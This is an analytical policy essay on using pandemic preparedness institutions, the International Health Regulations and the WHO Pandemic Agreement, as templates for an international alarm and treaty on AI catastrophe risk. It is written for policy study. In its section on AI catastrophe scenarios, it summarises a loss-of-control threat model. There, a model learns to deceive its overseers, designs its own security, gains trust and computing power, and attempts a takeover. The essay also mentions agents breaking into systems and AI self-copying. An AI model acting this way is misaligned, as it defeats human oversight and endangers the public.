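# Pandemic preparedness as a policy template for AI catastrophe risk

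## What pandemic preparedness is and why AI policy borrows from it

Pandemic preparedness is what governments, health services and international bodies do before a dangerous disease spreads, so that they notice it early and limit the harm. It includes laboratories that report unusual infections, laws that require doctors and states to warn of outbreaks, vaccine programmes, rehearsed plans and treaties. In the past few years, researchers and officials who worry about artificial intelligence have proposed AI versions of most of these. They believe that advanced AI could also cause a disaster, perhaps suddenly, and that governments have no comparable system to prepare for it.

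### The four stages of emergency policy

Emergency planners usually divide their work into four stages. In the United States these are mitigation, preparedness, response and recovery, a division that the trade publisher TechTarget traces to a guide the National Governors Association released in 1979. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) lists the four stages in China's Emergency Response Law as prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

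Nipah virus in Bangladesh provides a good example of the first. The virus is carried by bats and often kills the people it infects, and doctors first found outbreaks there in 2001. *A Roadmap of Primary Pandemic Prevention Through Spillover Investigation* (Gurley and Plowright, 2025) describes how investigators worked backwards from the patients. Many had drunk raw date palm sap, a winter delicacy that collectors catch in clay pots hung on the trees. Bats drink from the same pots and contaminate them with saliva and urine, and the virus remains stable in the sap. A simple cover over the pot and the sap stream, which some collectors were already using, keeps the bats out.

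Warning depends on surveillance, which in public health means continuously collecting and analysing data on disease so that authorities can act on it. Jay Varma, a physician who once led infectious disease programmes for New York City, describes the usual chain in Healthbeat's *How AI can make infectious disease surveillance smarter, faster, and more useful*. A patient feels ill and sees a doctor, who sends a specimen to a laboratory, which identifies the pathogen and tells the state or local health agency. The law requires this last step, and each American state keeps a list of notifiable diseases that doctors and laboratories must report. More generally, a notifiable event is one that the law obliges someone to report to an authority, usually within a fixed time. The International Health Regulations put a duty of this kind on countries. Varma notes that many reports still arrive by fax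 or phone, with duplicates and gaps that staff have to sort out by hand.

Response is action taken once the harmful event has begun, to contain it and limit the damage. Gurley and Plowright mention an ambitious plan by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, to deliver vaccines within 100 days of a new threat. Recovery is the slow work that follows, such as clinics catching up on routine childhood vaccinations missed during an epidemic.

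These stages overlap. Delivering a vaccine in 100 days requires having funded the research and the factories years earlier, so most of a good response happens in advance. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, used to treat preparedness as one stage among several and now treats it as a continuous cycle of planning, training, running exercises and making corrections.

### Preparedness and prevention at the source

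Preparedness is capacity that people build before a disaster so that they can detect it early and limit its harm. The United Nations defines it as the knowledge and capacity to anticipate, respond to and recover from disasters, whereas prevention means measures to avoid disaster risks altogether. SADC's *Key concepts* reproduces these definitions for southern African governments.

Health officials use "prevention" in two senses, which Markotter, Mettenleiter and colleagues separate in *Prevention of zoonotic spillover* (2023). Primary prevention lowers the likelihood of an outbreak by stopping a pathogen from passing from animals to people. Secondary prevention lowers the impact by using early detection, vaccines, drugs and sanitary measures to stop a small outbreak from growing into an epidemic. Markotter and colleagues would prefer to call the second "containment of infection" and keep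 the word "prevention" for the first.

Prevention at the source stops a hazard from arising. Examples are the cover on the sap pot and a decision not to build a dangerous AI system. An isolation ward and a government hotline for reporting AI emergencies are preparedness. A fairly reliable way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a measure changes the chance that the event begins or the amount of harm once it has begun.

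The test is harder to apply to AI because "the source" could be any of several stages. A company decides to train a system, then to use it internally, then perhaps to sell access or publish it. Strong data centre security prevents theft, but the dangerous system still exists. Virology has the same ambiguity, since a locked freezer prevents a pathogen from escaping but doesn't address which pathogens someone chose to store there.

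Writers on AI also blur the distinction between preparedness and prevention. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, define emergency preparedness as efforts to "predict, detect, or prevent" AI emergencies, so their term covers both. Zhang and colleagues use "preparedness" mainly for measures that make catastrophe less likely, and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. In ordinary usage, building codes are prevention and fire escapes are preparedness. A call for "AI preparedness" could therefore mean almost anything between a crisis telephone line and a ban on certain systems, and readers have to check which measures it proposes.

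### What an AI catastrophe would be

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Zhang and colleagues define a catastrophe as an event that causes at least as much death, injury or property destruction as a major natural disaster. In a footnote, they set the minimum at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, and note that this agrees with Chinese disaster planning and a 2025 Californian law on frontier AI.

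Dozens of casualties is a low threshold for a catastrophe, and the word also covers human extinction, which is what many people in this debate have in mind. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) divides this range into three grades of severity: systemic or national, global catastrophic, and existential. Severity matters for the comparison with health because response and recovery depend on enough people and institutions surviving to carry them out. Those stages therefore have much to offer at the bottom of the scale and very little at the top.

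Planners rely on a few standard scenarios. Wasil and colleagues described three in detail to examine how the American government would detect each threat and how it could respond.

The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. In the scenario, a company already has a model that speeds up its research two to three times, and early estimates for the successor are closer to ten times. Tests suggest that the successor is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably, and the evaluators doubt they could tell if it were lying. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but management refuses, arguing that a less careful rival would get there anyway. Within days or months the researchers no longer follow the system's experiments, and earlier versions of the system have designed most of the security around it. The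 system earns trust, obtains more computing power and eventually attempts a takeover. Wasil and colleagues admit that this particular story is unlikely on its own.

In the theft scenario, the developer responsibly stops work until it has adequate safeguards. While it waits, a foreign state steals the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, probably with an insider's help. In some cases, a thief can run the full model for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. The foreign state then either loses control of the system, as in the first story, or keeps control and uses it to attack other countries.

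In the biological scenario, a company tests a model, finds dangerous capabilities, adds safeguards it believes are sufficient, and publishes the model's weights openly. A few months later, someone discovers a cheap way around the safeguards. The model now reduces the skill and money needed to make a biological weapon, and helps buyers of materials evade screening. How much this would help an amateur is disputed. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, still considers the need for laboratories, trained staff and specialised equipment a real barrier, though a weakening one.

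Other planners use slightly different lists. Mengesha and colleagues list power concentration, loss of control, AI combined with biology, and AI combined with cyberattack. They don't list theft separately, and it is perhaps better understood as a route into the other scenarios than as a separate kind of disaster. Loss of control and biological weapons appear on almost every list.

Wasil and colleagues want governments to put most of their effort into prevention for theft and open release, because nobody can recall weights once they are out. For loss of control, they recommend intervening before the rapid acceleration starts. They found that most of the useful action in their scenarios comes early, which is slightly odd for a paper with "preparedness" in its title.

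### How the comparison entered AI policy

The link between AI and pandemics became widely known through a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The centre wrote that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as ...". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The centre noted in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that Meta's leaders did not sign.

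The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the May statement was a marketing ploy. It also reported that Elon Musk and many others had signed a letter two months earlier seeking a pause in AI development. A pause is an attempt to prevent harm at its source. The May statement named no measure, which was probably why so many people could sign it, including executives of the companies concerned.

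The statement also did not propose copying anything from public health; it only ranked AI with pandemics by the scale of the risk. The press release drew its comparisons mostly from nuclear weapons, quoting Oppenheimer and citing past cooperation against nuclear war. Its one passage about disease came from Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, who said that "pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19" and argued for setting up institutions before AI risks could take people by surprise. That October, the consensus paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) came closer to a programme. It drew on lessons from other safety-critical technologies and criticised governments for lacking the institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness.

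The proposal to borrow the machinery itself came in 2024, and Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, seems to have been among the first to make it. His essay *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, in the Georgetown Security Studies Review, starts by pointing out that President Biden's executive order on AI, then in force, told agencies to test models for dangerous capabilities but didn't tell anyone what to do if a test found them. Wasil wrote that if the Department of Energy found a model that could help to develop new weapons of mass destruction, the government would have to invent its response on the spot.

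Wasil's model for improvement was the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which Congress created after COVID-19. The office sits close to the president, assesses biological threats as a whole, sorts out which agency does what, runs drills and advises on international cooperation. Wasil thought an AI office could do each of these things. The longer paper with Smith and colleagues followed within months. It listed gaps in federal readiness and recommended ways to address them.

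Wasil gave two main reasons for the comparison. Both kinds of threat are time-critical, so a government that starts organising only after the alarm is raised has already lost critical time. Both are also uncertain, because officials cannot know which pathogen or AI system will cause harm, when it will happen, or how likely it is. Wasil and colleagues therefore plan for plausible threats instead of waiting for certainty.

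These are decent reasons, but they apply equally well to terrorism and cyberattack, which Wasil and colleagues cite alongside pandemics. Plans made because of uncertainty can also fail because of it. Mengesha and colleagues point to Britain, which had ranked an influenza pandemic as its top risk for years and then faced a coronavirus that spread through people without symptoms.

Wasil acknowledged limits to the comparison. Scientists understand pathogens far better than they understand frontier AI systems, and some of the most worrying systems did not yet exist when he wrote. Governments regulate dangerous biological research and confine it to approved facilities, while the strongest AI is built by private companies that want to move quickly. Pandemic threats all involve biological agents, but an AI emergency might come from a terrorist using a chatbot, a foreign rival or a system that nobody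 controls.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that AI developers' published safety plans concentrate on testing models and restricting their release, and contain little about what companies and governments would do together if those measures failed. He argues that even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time is unlikely to contain everything in a complex system. Health, nuclear safety and cybersecurity all assign notification and coordination duties before a crisis, and he wants AI governance to do the same. He still thinks prevention gives the best expected return against existential risk, but his claim is about where additional effort would do the most good.

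The idea has spread. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites both of Wasil's 2024 pieces.

But pandemic preparedness comes with assumptions. Specialists commonly treat the next pandemic as a matter of when, not if, as *One Health in the public mind* does, and that may be realistic for a natural hazard. Frontier AI, however, exists because identifiable companies choose to build it. Which preparedness measures would work for AI, and does a government that adopts them also accept, perhaps without noticing, that disaster is coming and that prevention is no longer the main task?

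## The International Health Regulations as a model for an AI alarm

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the rules under which countries detect dangerous outbreaks and warn each other. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, administers them. *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19* (Lundgren, Klamberg et al., 2020) counted 196 countries as parties. The current version dates from 2005, and WHO's members last amended it in 2024. The IHR are the obvious model for an international AI alarm because they already settle who has to report, what, how fast and to whom.

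### From a sick patient to a global alarm

The IHR first require each country to have certain abilities of its own, called core capacities. Under the full text, which accompanies WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), local clinics must be able to notice more illness or death than is normal for the place and season, and to report it upwards. National officials must be able to assess any urgent report within 48 hours. Countries get five years to build these capacities, with extensions of up to four more.

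Each country also names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The UK's focal point needs the health department's approval before it reports a confirmed case of a listed disease, but it must still notify WHO within 24 hours of confirmation, according to the government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*.

Countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and any new subtype of human influenza. For other worrying events, officials work through four questions in Annex 2 of the IHR:

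1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four questions in Annex 2 of the regulations is yes. Under the guidance, an event can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill, provided that it could do great harm, and officials don't need to know the cause. Both features would be useful for AI, where the people who first notice a problem may not understand it.

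A country must send the notification within 24 hours of assessing the event, but the article on notification sets no deadline for the assessment itself. During the last round of negotiations, Russia, Malaysia, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed a 48-hour limit (WHO, 2023), but the final article doesn't include it. The regulations require only that a country be capable of assessing events within 48 hours, which is a softer duty, so a government that would rather not know about an event can delay assessing it.

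Partly for this reason, WHO doesn't rely on governments alone. It can take up reports from other sources, such as doctors or the press, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to reply. If it turns down WHO's offer of help and the danger is large enough, WHO should pass what it knows to other countries (before 2024, the text said "may"). Countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about dangers abroad that reach them through imported cases or contaminated goods. A government that hides an outbreak therefore risks having its neighbours report it.

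The alarm is the public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. WHO's Director-General can declare one for an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The Director-General first consults the affected country and gets non-binding advice from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, at least one of whom should be the affected country's nominee. That country can put its case to the committee but can't ask for a postponement.

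After a declaration, the Director-General issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening travellers or treating cargo. Although a declaration is the strongest alarm in global health, these recommendations are non-binding under the IHR, and they lapse after three months unless the Director-General extends them. A declaration also draws money and attention that an ordinary outbreak wouldn't get.

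### Binding countries by default

An ordinary treaty binds a country only after its government ratifies it, often with its parliament's approval. The IHR instead bind every WHO member that doesn't opt out, as Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Updated* (2026) explains. A government that objects must tell the Director-General before a deadline. It can also reject only part of the text, though other countries may then object to the exception.

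The 2024 amendments show how much time the opt-out rule saves. Negotiators worked from November 2022 to May 2024, and the member states adopted the result by consensus on 1 June 2024, according to the European Commission. WHO formally notified countries that September. They had ten months to refuse, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for nearly all those that did not. No parliament could delay them by failing to schedule a vote. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which needs ratification, was adopted in May 2025 and is not yet open for signature. However, the opt-out rule does not shorten the negotiation, which took a year and a half for the amendments.

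It also makes refusal easy. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline, although it had asked for the 48-hour limit two years earlier under a different president. Its health secretary and secretary of state cited national sovereignty. The country had already announced that it was leaving WHO.

Under the amendments, each country designates a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the rules are carried out at home, since a focal point mostly passes messages. A new financing mechanism helps poorer countries find money for their core capacities, mainly by identifying gaps and seeking voluntary contributions. A committee of all the member countries oversees implementation, but its founding article makes it consultative and "non-punitive", so it can't penalise anyone.

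The fourth change is a higher level of alarm, the pandemic emergency. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely across several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The disease must also require a coordinated response from whole governments and societies. The change came from criticism, reported by Lundgren and colleagues, that WHO could only declare a single level of alert or stay silent. But almost every clause of the IHR that mentions a pandemic emergency applies equally to any other PHEIC, so WHO can use the new level to warn governments that the situation is worse but can do little more about it.

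### What the alarm has achieved

WHO declared its first PHEIC in April 2009, for swine flu. It has since declared PHEICs for polio (May 2014), Ebola in West Africa (August 2014), Zika (February 2016), Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (July 2019), COVID-19 (January 2020), mpox (July 2022 and August 2024) and the Ebola epidemic of 2026.

The system did poorly in its hardest test, COVID-19. WHO staff learned of the cluster in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on a city website and from online reports. The next day they asked China to verify it, and China answered on 3 January, past the 24-hour limit. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring a PHEIC, so the Director-General waited. He declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again.

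Most governments then did little. Lundgren and colleagues found that 101 of 180 countries declared a national state of emergency in the first half of 2020, but very few did so in the weeks after the PHEIC. Nearly all the declarations came between early March and early April, after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March, a word that had no legal force in the IHR at the time. Lundgren and colleagues do not claim that the word caused the rush. Case numbers were climbing in the same weeks, and a government can do a great deal without declaring an emergency. Still, it's hard to find much sign that the formal alarm led governments to act.

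Compliance has long been a problem. Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026), in *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime*, write that countries greeted the IHR as a milestone and then often failed to carry them out. Governments also have a good reason not to report outbreaks, because other countries tend to punish those that do. When South African scientists announced the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, Britain, the European Union, the United States and others banned travellers from southern Africa within days. Under the IHR, countries must choose the least restrictive measure that works and explain to WHO within 48 hours any extra measure that seriously disrupts travel. WHO can ask a country to reconsider a measure but cannot force it to.

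The alarm came much faster in 2026. On 5 May, health authorities in Ituri province, in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, received an alert about an illness killing an unusual number of people, including health workers. A laboratory in Kinshasa identified Bundibugyo virus, a relatively rare cause of Ebola, on 15 May, according to The ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* (2026). WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 May and found that the outbreak did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency, according to WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergency* (2026). (The ICIR dates the declaration to 16 May.) WHO also advised against closing borders, saying that closures push people onto unmonitored informal crossings, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026).

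WHO declared a PHEIC twelve days after the first alert, but the epidemic kept growing. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in Congo by 17 November, about double the WHO figures from late August. The PHEIC remained in force. Uganda, which had received the same warning, quickly controlled its outbreak and had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The two countries are hard to compare because eastern Congo is at war and had far more cases to begin with. There was also no approved vaccine for this virus. Still, a prompt alarm helps a country much more if it can act on the warning.

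### Translating the parts

The closest thing to an AI counterpart is a communication channel for AI incidents between the United States and China. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' statements. The Chinese statement refers to "AI incidents", and the American one refers to "SI incidents" because Trump wants to rename AI "super intelligence".

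Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed days earlier that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security, LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026) reported. In November he spoke of warning the other side promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In September neither government had explained what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments have agreed to warn each other, but they haven't settled nearly everything that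 the IHR specify.

The focal point is the easiest part to copy. An AI version would be an office in each country that foreign officials can reach at any hour, with staff who can understand a technical report and quickly reach a minister, even at night. Finding such people may be harder than it sounds. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to talk about AI, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

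Deciding what to report is harder. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* already differ on the threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that one trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would catch trouble earlier than Chan's, which might trigger a warning only after the hospital has shut down, but it would presumably also produce many more alerts, some of them trivial.

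The four questions in Annex 2 look like a way to settle this, and their wording can be adapted to AI quite easily. Officials could ask whether an AI event has done or could do serious harm, whether it is unusual, whether it could cross borders, and whether it might lead other governments to block a product or restrict trade. For the theft of a leading model, the answer to at least two of these questions would be yes, which seems right.

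Many lesser events would also have to be reported. Health officials know roughly how many people die of pneumonia in a given province in January, so they can recognise an unusual number. Nobody has a comparable baseline for AI agents, and new models regularly do things that their developers didn't expect. Most AI products are also available in many countries at once. Officials could therefore answer yes to both "unusual" and "could cross borders" for almost any fault in a popular chatbot, and the two-out-of-four rule would require them to report it. A workable AI version would probably have to make serious actual or potential harm a requirement and use the other questions only to rank the events that meet it. It could also copy the short list of diseases that countries must always report. Theft of a frontier model's weights and an AI system copying itself outside its developer's control would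 be reasonable first entries.

It also matters who receives the report. Under the IHR, a government reports to WHO, which normally keeps the information from other countries until it has declared a PHEIC, confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders or found that local control is likely to fail. Over the American-Chinese channel, each government would report directly to its main rival. An honest account of what went wrong may also reveal how capable a system is or how poorly it was guarded. Trump said after the summit that the United States would not share its AI advances with China, so either side would want to describe only a fairly narrow range of incidents in full. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. A neutral body would help, but nobody has yet created one for AI with anything like WHO's standing.

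A channel between two governments can also close. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but made little use of it afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Officials are often reluctant to make the first call on a line that has long been silent. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking", and the hotline's record supports this.

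Even without a vaccine, health workers can respond to an epidemic by isolating the sick, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. The response to an AI alarm would depend on the event. If an agent was breaking into computers, governments could tell operators which flaw to fix and ask cloud companies to look for copies of the agent. If thieves had published a model that could help to make biological weapons, governments could ask sellers of DNA and laboratory equipment to tighten their checks. Non-binding advice may be enough for measures like these, because most of the people receiving it would want to protect themselves. It would be a weak way to get a company to switch off a profitable system that it wanted to keep running.

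Speed is another difficulty. The IHR allow a country 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to report it. The Director-General can then spend 48 hours trying to reach agreement with the country before turning to the Emergency Committee, so the process could take five days. Thieves could copy a model's weights many times in that period. An alarm this slow would still be useful for harm that builds over weeks, or for warning the next victims, but an AI version would need to let an official send a first warning within hours and leave arguments about its status for later.

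The opt-out device would be the hardest part of the IHR to copy for AI. It works because countries had already joined WHO by ordinary means, and WHO's constitution gives their assembly the power to make such rules. No AI body has that power, so governments would first have to negotiate and ratify a founding treaty. An AI alarm would also be more vulnerable to a refusal like the American rejection of the 2024 amendments. The IHR can survive the loss of one country, even a large one, because outbreaks can start anywhere. But many of the leading AI developers are American, so an AI alarm would miss most of what it was meant to detect if the United States opted out. A deal between two countries that host so much of the industry may therefore be a better start than it looks, even if it leaves all other countries uninformed.

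### When a company knows first

All of this assumes that a government has information to report. In public health it usually does, because the doctors and laboratory staff who see an outbreak first have a legal duty to report it. They didn't make the virus and don't lose money when the outbreak becomes public. The IHR could therefore place duties on states and leave each state to collect the information at home.

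The first to know about an AI incident is usually the company that built the system. It holds the logs, employs most of the people who can interpret them, and could lose customers or face an investigation if the news gets out. Triolo points out that the American and Chinese governments would need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on a threshold for telling each other. Some national reporting laws exist, with mixed results so far. Where they are weak, a government could comply fully with an international agreement and still report nothing, because nobody had told it about any incidents.

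The IHR deal with silent governments by accepting reports from other sources, and this would also work for silent companies, up to a point. An AI focal point could take reports from employees, cloud providers, security researchers and victims, and give the company 24 hours to reply. The rule on imported cases also carries over well. VOA mentions that Australia reported that an agent built on OpenAI's technology had breached a government health data portal, which is roughly what a country does when it finds a disease in a traveller from abroad. Such reporting works when someone outside the company is harmed.

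An AI alarm modelled on the IHR would fail if the evidence stayed inside the company. In the loss-of-control scenario from Wasil and colleagues, the early signs are worrying test results and an internal argument, and no outsider would notice either. The IHR have a similar weakness because, as Eccleston-Turner and colleagues point out, an outbreak mostly has to appear in people before it triggers them. That still leaves time to contain a disease, but a loss-of-control alarm that waited for visible harm would come well after the point at which Wasil and colleagues wanted governments to step in.

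An AI version would therefore have to depart from the IHR in a few ways. It would need to cover dangerous test results as well as accidents, which is a fairly small change because the IHR already define an event to include an occurrence that only creates the potential for disease. The reporting deadline would have to run from when the company discovers the problem, because a deadline that ran from the end of its assessment would let it investigate for weeks before having to notify anyone. Officials would also need the right to inspect logs, because a company's summary of its own accident is weak evidence.

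The Omicron bans suggest one more change, which is to keep early reports confidential, as WHO does, and reserve the heavy penalties for concealment. If a company loses customers after reporting a near miss and a quieter rival doesn't, other companies will learn to stay quiet. But confidentiality can also keep the warning from the people who most need it, the other developers running similar systems. WHO gives countries what they need to protect themselves before it tells the public. An AI regulator could similarly send developers a technical description that leaves out the company's name, though with so few companies at the frontier, most of them would probably guess.

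## The WHO Pandemic Agreement as a model for an AI treaty

The International Health Regulations (IHR) are mainly about warning other countries. They do much less to settle who gets vaccines, and during COVID-19 wealthy countries bought enough doses to cover their populations several times over while poorer ones waited. The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to settle this before the next pandemic. It's a useful case for anyone who wants an AI treaty, because the talks began while the pandemic was still going on, all WHO members could take part, and the negotiators still haven't finished.

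### Five years of talks

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, decided in December 2021 to set up a negotiating body. The body had until May 2024 to finish (WHO, 2025). It missed that deadline, and the assembly gave it another year.

Negotiators agreed the full text at 01:57 on 16 April 2025. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025) describes a last session of more than 24 hours, in which the final dispute was about technology transfer, which means helping manufacturers in poorer countries make the products themselves. Some governments wanted it strictly voluntary and others wanted stronger obligations. The assembly adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. People's Health Movement's *World Health Assembly 78* records 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions.

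KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* reports that governments could only get the votes for the agreement by putting off the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The annex will settle the hardest question, which is on what terms countries share dangerous pathogens and receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments.

A new working group had until May 2026 to write the agreement's annex. In March, WHO (2026) announced an extra session for the end of April, but that session also ended without a text. The assembly was due to approve a draft annex in May and discussed an extension instead. Every member state supported one, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new deadline is May 2027.

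The group's ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026, after two weeks, still without a text. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the delegates that "the deadline is the next pandemic". WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) records that the members reaffirmed the May 2027 target. Boursorama reports that they will meet three more times between January and March.

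### Why nobody can sign it yet

Under Article 31 of the text that WHO (2025) published, the agreement opens for signature only after the assembly has adopted the annex. (KBIA's headline calls the treaty "signed", but no country has been able to sign it.)

This rule protects poorer countries in particular, because the annex contains much of what they would gain from the treaty. If rich countries could ratify the main text by itself, they would have less reason to finish the annex. Similarly, Article 12 requires all parts of the sharing system to start at the same time, so that countries don't begin handing over samples years before anyone owes them vaccines. But under this rule, one unfinished annex delays the whole treaty, including the articles on prevention, health workers and supply chains that everybody has already accepted.

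After signing the agreement, each country has to ratify it, and in many countries the legislature will take part in that decision. In Canada, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a critical account of the treaty, the government would normally put the signed text before parliament for at least 21 sitting days, after which the cabinet would decide. The agreement takes effect thirty days after the sixtieth ratification. The parties would hold their first conference within a year of that date, and would wait until their second to approve a mechanism that helps countries carry out their duties. Even if the negotiators meet the 2027 deadline, the treaty could easily take until the end of the decade to become fully operational.

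### The bargain in Article 12

Article 12 covers what manufacturers would owe in a pandemic emergency, the higher of the two alert levels in the IHR. Each "participating manufacturer" would sign a contract giving WHO rapid access to a target of 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests it was producing for the disease. The manufacturer would donate at least 10 per cent of its production and reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for WHO at affordable prices. These products would go to countries according to risk and need, whether or not they had supplied the pathogen.

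The percentages are clearer than the other terms. Only the 10 per cent donation is a firm minimum, because the 20 per cent is a target that a company may miss. The annex must also define a participating manufacturer. Munoz Tellez (2025), of the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, lists a definition that would include universities, non-profits and state-owned bodies as well as companies. For a public health emergency of international concern that falls short of a pandemic emergency, Article 12 requires the annex to contain benefit-sharing provisions but gives no percentages.

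Wealthy countries accept the 20 per cent but dislike making it a condition for using pathogen data. They want countries to upload the genetic sequence of a new pathogen quickly to a database that scientists anywhere can use easily. In January 2020, Chinese scientists put the genome of the new coronavirus in a public database, which was part of the reason vaccines came so quickly. Restrictions could also slow basic research. To learn how a virus enters human cells, for example, a scientist has to analyse its genetic data together with data on human proteins, which is harder if one of the two can only be used under a contract.

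Poorer countries remember what happened after that upload. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that they want "ironclad guarantees" that if they share a sample, they will receive the resulting drugs and vaccines. Some propose a database open only to registered users who have signed a contract with WHO, which is somewhat similar to WHO's existing arrangement for pandemic influenza. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that nearly all the regional blocs that spoke at the opening of the September round brought up contracts.

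These positions are hard to reconcile because a country shares its pathogen sequence months before it receives a vaccine, if it receives one at all. Sharing takes an afternoon, and after that anyone can copy the sequence, so the country has nothing left to withhold. It can protect itself only by getting a binding promise first, but rich countries fear that the paperwork for such a promise will slow down the vaccine.

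James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, suggests attaching the conditions to products instead. Researchers could use the data freely, but a company that wanted to sell the resulting vaccine in a member country would first have to sign a contract with some guarantee of fairness. Sangeeta Shashikant, a legal adviser to the advocacy group Third World Network, replies that poorer countries would lose their bargaining power under this plan. If WHO had to ask a company for a contract five years later, the company could refuse.

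The same dispute extends to details that look technical, such as when a country should report a pathogen. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the Third World Network, reports that many governments, especially in developed countries, want a country to notify WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worries that a country might otherwise keep quiet about a pathogen because nobody is ill yet. Other governments want to assess the risk before reporting, because scientists may find such a pathogen in a remote animal population where it poses no immediate danger to people.

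One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that his side can't accept a duty to share while developed countries refuse to share benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. The complaint is reasonable, since a vaccine is most useful before an outbreak becomes a pandemic. But sharing benefits that early would make the bargain more expensive for manufacturers, who would owe products far more often.

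### Soft duties and an absent power

Most of the agreement's other obligations are mild. Governments must promote technology transfer, but only "as mutually agreed", so the owner of a technology can refuse. During a pandemic, they must "consider" reserving some of their purchased vaccines for countries in difficulty, but they may decide against it. Their funding duties are subject to national law and available resources. Disputes between two countries go to arbitration only if both agree in writing. The implementation mechanism will be "non-punitive", like the committee created by the IHR amendments.

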